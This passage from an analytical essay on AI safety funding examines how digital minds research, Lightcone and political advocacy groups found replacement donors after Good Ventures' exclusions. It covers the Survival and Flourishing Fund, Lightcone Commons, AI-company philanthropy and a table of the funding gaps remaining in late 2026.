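Other donors soon began funding the field. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the field, reports that Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation Fund launched the Digital Sentience Consortium. The consortium offered research fellowships, support for people moving into the field, and money for projects on law, governance and public communication. Longview invited a new round of proposals in 2026, due in July, according to *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*. This round also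 offered grants to start new organisations.

A reliable total for the field's current funding is hard to find. The largest figure in *Digital Minds in 2025* is the Astera Institute's plan to spend more than $600 million over ten years on neuroscience, including how the brain produces conscious experience. That figure would be a misleading estimate of the field's funding because the work is mainly research on brains, though the results may help people think about AI.

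Signs of growth are clearer in the number of people and organisations. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reports that three training programmes, including MATS, were running fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience. It also names two new organisations: Reciprocal Research, which studies AI consciousness through experiments, and Cambridge Digital Minds, which examines the social and political consequences. Anthropic planned for some of its research fellows to work on the welfare of AI models.

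A funder who isn't worried about public ridicule could still reject this research as premature. A commenter on the 2024 announcement thought most of the questions could wait until AI matched human abilities, because such AI could help answer them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that by then society might already be changing rapidly and contain vast numbers of digital minds. He thought it about 75% likely that little or no AI suffering would occur before that point, but he didn't find this very reassuring. Another commenter compared the problem to factory farming, which became harder to undo once many people depended on cheap meat.

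### Why the two recovered differently

Both kinds of work lost access to the same donor, but digital minds research found others more easily, partly because Open Philanthropy named it in the 2024 announcement and asked interested donors to get in touch. The announcement didn't name rationalist institutions, and a commenter asked how potential donors were supposed to learn about the areas it had left out. Lightcone partly made up for this by publicising its own position, and Rose told readers who shared Lightcone's goals that it could reasonably be among their best options.

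The size and timing of donations mattered too. A fellowship programme that raises half its budget can support half as many fellows. But Lightcone has a mortgage, a building to maintain and a small team that works across many projects, so it expected to close if it raised less than 70% of its normal budget. It therefore needed its money together and on time, while donors to digital minds research could start small and give more each year.

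Lightcone lacked institutional support even though some rich donors liked unusual work. McCaleb gave it $1 million in 2023, and his Navigation Fund later joined the digital minds consortium. Some institutions may share Good Ventures' reluctance to be associated with rationalists. Habryka doubted that the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund would support Lightcone again, because he expected the fund's new leaders to worry more about their reputation. Other new AI safety programmes fund only research, which rules out a website or a conference venue, however good its reputation.

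Good Ventures reopened to digital minds research in October 2025, after other donors had begun to build the field. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which team would handle the work or whether to invite applications, so the reopening can explain little of the growth in 2025. It may explain more of the growth in 2026, but the consortium was also expanding its support that year, and public interest in AI consciousness was rising. Grants from Coefficient specifically for digital minds would be better evidence that the exclusion had held the field back, especially if they went to projects the consortium had wanted to fund but couldn't afford.

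## How far other donors fill each kind of gap

When Good Ventures did not fund digital minds research, Longview, Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund soon paid for some of it. This is *replacement funding*, money that takes the place of what another funder withholds or withdraws. If there is enough of it, one funder's limit leaves no gap in the field.

### From a refusal to a replacement grant

A replacement donor has to learn that a group needs money, judge its work, be willing to be associated with it and still have money to give. If the chances of passing these steps are 60%, 50%, 80% and 50%, they multiply to give any one donor a 12% chance of making the grant. The chance that at least one of ten such donors makes it, if they decide independently, is 72%. If worries about reputation reduce each donor's chance of being willing to be associated with the group from 80% to 20%, that 72% falls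 to 26%.

Donors often don't decide independently. If the ten ask the same few advisers, they may have only three separate opinions among them, which would cut the group's chance to 32% even with the original figures. The Center for AI Policy may have had this problem when eight funding sources turned it down.

The gap left by a cap is easier to fill because good grants go unfunded across the field, so donors with different tastes can each find something to fund. They don't have to find the neglected work, because the capped funder can move its own money there. In the earlier model with a cap of $28 million, suppose a new donor gives $6 million to research alone. The capped funder then moves some of its own money out of research, and advocacy ends up with $7.2 million instead of $6 million. If the funder excludes advocacy instead of having a cap, the same gift helps research and training,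 but advocacy stays at $2 million.

But a budget cap can leave a much larger gap than a funder's exclusions. Good Ventures said its 2024 exits came to less than 10% of any area, or about $17 million of Open Philanthropy's AI safety commitments that year. By Manifund's figures, the other funders gave about $157 million in 2025, so they could have covered the $17 million with roughly a ninth of their giving. If a cap had halved Coefficient's $409 million, the shortfall would have exceeded the other funders' total giving.

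An exclusion may also make other donors suspect that the work is risky. Suppose a donor thinks one in five groups of some kind would cause trouble, and that the largest funder refuses 90% of the troublesome groups and half of the others. An unexplained refusal raises the donor's estimate of the chance that a particular group is troublesome from 20% to 31%. If the funder has announced that it refuses every group of that kind, the estimate stays at 20%, because the refusal is no evidence about that particular group.

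This is a good argument for publishing exclusions. Donors could also see where they are needed and know that their gift wasn't just replacing money the largest funder would have given. But publicity mainly helps with the first step, hearing about the need. In the example, it can raise a donor's chance of hearing from 60% to at most 100%, which wouldn't make up for a fall in willingness from 80% to 20%. Digital minds research benefited from a public announcement partly because several donors didn't share Good Ventures' reluctance. For most of its other exclusions, Good Ventures published nothing that donors could use.

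### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has been the most important alternative for groups that Good Ventures won't support. Jaan Tallinn provided its money in 2025, and twelve evaluators advised him, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. For each application, an evaluator estimated how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn similarly estimated how useful it would be to follow each evaluator's advice. Software used these estimates to propose grants, and Tallinn could adjust the final amounts.

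A group doesn't need majority support under this system. Encode, which promotes AI bills, received a recommendation of $516,000, with $504,000 from a panel of three evaluators and $12,000 from the main panel of six. A committee that voted on each grant might well have given it nothing. Unusual or controversial work therefore has a better chance here than at a funder where several people must agree.

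*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that the round recommended $34.3 million, of which about $29 million went to AI. About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. Matching encourages groups to find more supporters, but it is least useful to a group that all other donors avoid.

Some of the money went to work that Good Ventures had dropped. The Foundation for American Innovation was recommended for $777,000, more than either of its two grants from Open Philanthropy. Lightcone was recommended for $1.3 million, before the deduction for the FTX settlement. The Agent Foundations Field Network, which works in an area where Open Philanthropy reportedly found most research too weak, had two recommendations totaling $244,000. Three advocacy groups, Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project, were recommended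 for a total of about $1.7 million.

Tallinn's money did not cover all the good applications. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund simulated what it would have recommended with another $15 million. The three advocacy groups together would have received about $1.2 million more, and the Foundation for American Innovation $230,000 more. But the largest addition for a single group, $1.2 million, would have gone to METR, which tests what advanced AI models can do. FAR.AI, a technical group that Coefficient supports, would have received another $610,000.

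The fund has its own limits. It restricts grants to 501(c)(4) organisations, and evaluators abstain when they are too close to an applicant. It guarantees consideration only to applicants that have won a *speculation grant*, a quick award made before the main round, although evaluators can admit others.

Evaluators are also short of time. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 round had more than 200 applications after an initial screening, and that the fund expects each evaluator to spend 30 hours. That averages about nine minutes per application, though evaluators don't have to study them all. Mowshowitz, who has taken part four times, usually spends far longer and would gladly have recommended far more money than the round had.

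The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. It has also become less independent of Good Ventures' donors, because it recommended $29 million of Moskovitz's money in its main round. This could let him support work that Good Ventures avoids without having to examine every grant. But if he follows only the evaluators whose choices he is comfortable with, that work could end up with no more funding than before.

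### Small grants and shared rounds

New projects often need grants too small for a large funder to have time to assess. For years many of them applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which accepted applications at any time. Its managers typically spent 3 to 10 hours a week on grants and the rest of their time working in the field. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, from 2017 it made more than 820 grants averaging about $43,000, for a total of just under $35 million. Coefficient gave one research organisation more than four times that total in a single grant in 2026.

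The fund closed in August 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, explains in *Closing the LTFF* that the managers had found more valuable things to do and that other funders now made many grants of this kind. But he also describes a limit much like the unwritten ones around Good Ventures. Many of the grants that excited him most went to individuals, companies or work close to policy and advocacy, and created legal or reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Over time he began to fit the grants he would consider to what the centre could handle. He thought this choice was reasonable for the centre, but he did not want to keep making it.

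A group that Good Ventures had refused for reputational reasons could face the same objection at the Long-Term Future Fund, which was less than a hundredth the size of Good Ventures. The fund had no rule against such groups, but their applications took more work and carried more risk, so fewer were worth pursuing.

The centre's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time team but started with only about $1 million. Most of its grants will be below $150,000, and it could make about seven of that size before needing more donations. It will fund technical research, governance and fieldbuilding, with a small minority of grants on subjects such as digital sentience. It won't fund work on biological or nuclear risks unless AI is involved. Parikh expects the new fund to keep considering unusual grants, and the centre is trying to make them easier to process.

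Manifund puts Longview Philanthropy's AI safety giving at $60 million in 2025, compared with the $35 million it lists for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longview also runs the Emerging Challenges Fund, which, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, pools money from about 2,000 people and can respond to urgent requests within days. The fund selects grants mainly for their effect on global catastrophic risks. Longview has been willing to support digital minds research but turned down the Center for AI Policy, so a donor that fills one of Good Ventures' gaps won't necessarily fill another.

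Lightcone Commons, which Habryka launched in July 2026, tries to make several steps of filling a funding gap easier for donors. Donors see the same applications, can follow any evaluator they trust and split the cost of grants they agree on in proportion to their budgets. If one donor has $10 million, another has $2 million and both want a project to get $120,000, they pay $100,000 and $20,000. Nobody can veto another donor's grant. 501(c)(4) groups, companies and individuals can apply.

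In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, with recommendations due in late October. The planned contributions came to about $24 million, including $10 million from Tallinn if others gave as much, about $5 million from Moskovitz, and about $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where Parikh also works. About four fifths of the money would therefore come from donors already active in the field, and the platform mostly changes how they choose grants.

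Its evaluators also overlap with those of the older fund. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advise both funds. Several others are prominent rationalists, so rationalist projects will find evaluators who know them well, but a conservative think tank may not. Moskovitz's participation is surprising given his wish to leave that community. At the standard platform fee of 3%, his $5 million would earn Lightcone up to $150,000, though the fee has to cover the platform's running costs.

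### Money from AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any of these donors. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave only about $41 million that year, almost none of it for AI safety. That December it awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

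Its giving has since grown quickly. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million. Those sums cover all its programmes, including medical research and another $50 million for 163 community nonprofits. Manifund's estimate of $250 million for AI safety in 2026 is plausible but still a forecast.

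The foundation describes its AI resilience programme as support for "practical technical solutions". That description fits research and security much better than lobbying or a rationalist website. A group that investigates or criticises OpenAI also has reason to avoid depending on a foundation whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares.

AI companies have been most willing to fund technical work. UK AISI reports that OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which has £27 million available from governments, companies and philanthropists. Four AI companies and several philanthropists also set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

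Anthropic's founders and staff could eventually give far more. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at its November 2026 IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares, but many employees can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027. These pledges are not yet grants, and nobody has said how much will go to AI safety.

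Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. Even one percent of that would be $370 million, more than twice what all the funders in Manifund's table except Coefficient gave in 2025. Many of Anthropic's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism, so AI safety is a likely choice for their donations, as AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes. But the money depends on AI companies' share prices, and The Next Web warns that a crash would also cut the budget for scrutinising AI.

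Mowshowitz expects that new donors, left to themselves, will choose safe, well-known groups, rely on conservative intermediaries that all make the same mistakes, and often hold on to their money for years. Such donors would help fill the gap left by a budget cap, because a cap leaves safe groups short of money too. They would do little for an excluded group unless their giving led Coefficient or another large funder to free up money for it.

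Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, if shareholders approve. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the fund will not pay for lobbying or political giving. The fund's shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price, so one of the largest new sources of money already excludes some of the work with the fewest donors. Employees can still support advocacy personally, and staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI already give to political campaigns.

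### Which gaps remain in late 2026

The table leaves out donors whose pledges have not yet led to grants. It lists Coefficient wherever Good Ventures or Coefficient's other donors have supported the work.

| Subarea | Donors willing to fund it | Likely gap in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | Coefficient, Survival and Flourishing Fund, UK AISI and its partners, AI companies | Mainly new or small projects |
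| Agent foundations | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Moderate, if the work is good |
| Political advocacy | Survival and Flourishing Fund within limits, Future of Life Institute, Coefficient for some groups | Probably several million dollars a year |
| Right-leaning policy groups | Survival and Flourishing Fund, other donors advised by Coefficient, Good Ventures case by case | Small for existing groups |
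| Rationalist institutions | Tallinn and individual donors | Small in dollars, but serious for Lightcone |
| Digital minds research | Longview, Macroscopic, Navigation Fund, Good Ventures since October 2025 | Probably small |
| Outreach to high-school students | No replacement that the head of Leaf knew of | Small in dollars, but nearly complete |

Outside technical research, political advocacy probably has the largest funding gap in dollars. The $1.2 million that three groups could have used in 2025 is a reasonable minimum for work that meets the Survival and Flourishing Fund's standard, since the list left out groups that never applied. The Center for AI Policy would have needed another $1.6 million a year. A total gap of $2 million to $10 million seems plausible, but someone who shared funders' doubts about the Center would choose the lower end. More money has entered the field since then,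 so some of the gap may have closed.

The $230,000 that the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning group, might have received is a small sum for any of these donors, and Good Ventures' partial return should make that money easier to find. But if Habryka is right that the old limit discouraged people from founding right-leaning groups, replacement funding can't close the gap quickly, because there are few applicants.

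One donor could cover Lightcone's remaining funding gap for 2026, so the size of the gap matters less than Lightcone's dependence on a few people. Digital minds research has a broader base of donors.

The gap for small projects exists in all these subareas. The Transformative AI Fund's founders say they could use several times their initial $1 million, and they expect organisations to become scarcer than money as AI wealth arrives. They think a pilot project often depends on a first grant of $25,000. A shortage of such grants in 2026 could therefore leave the larger donors of 2027 with fewer groups to fund.
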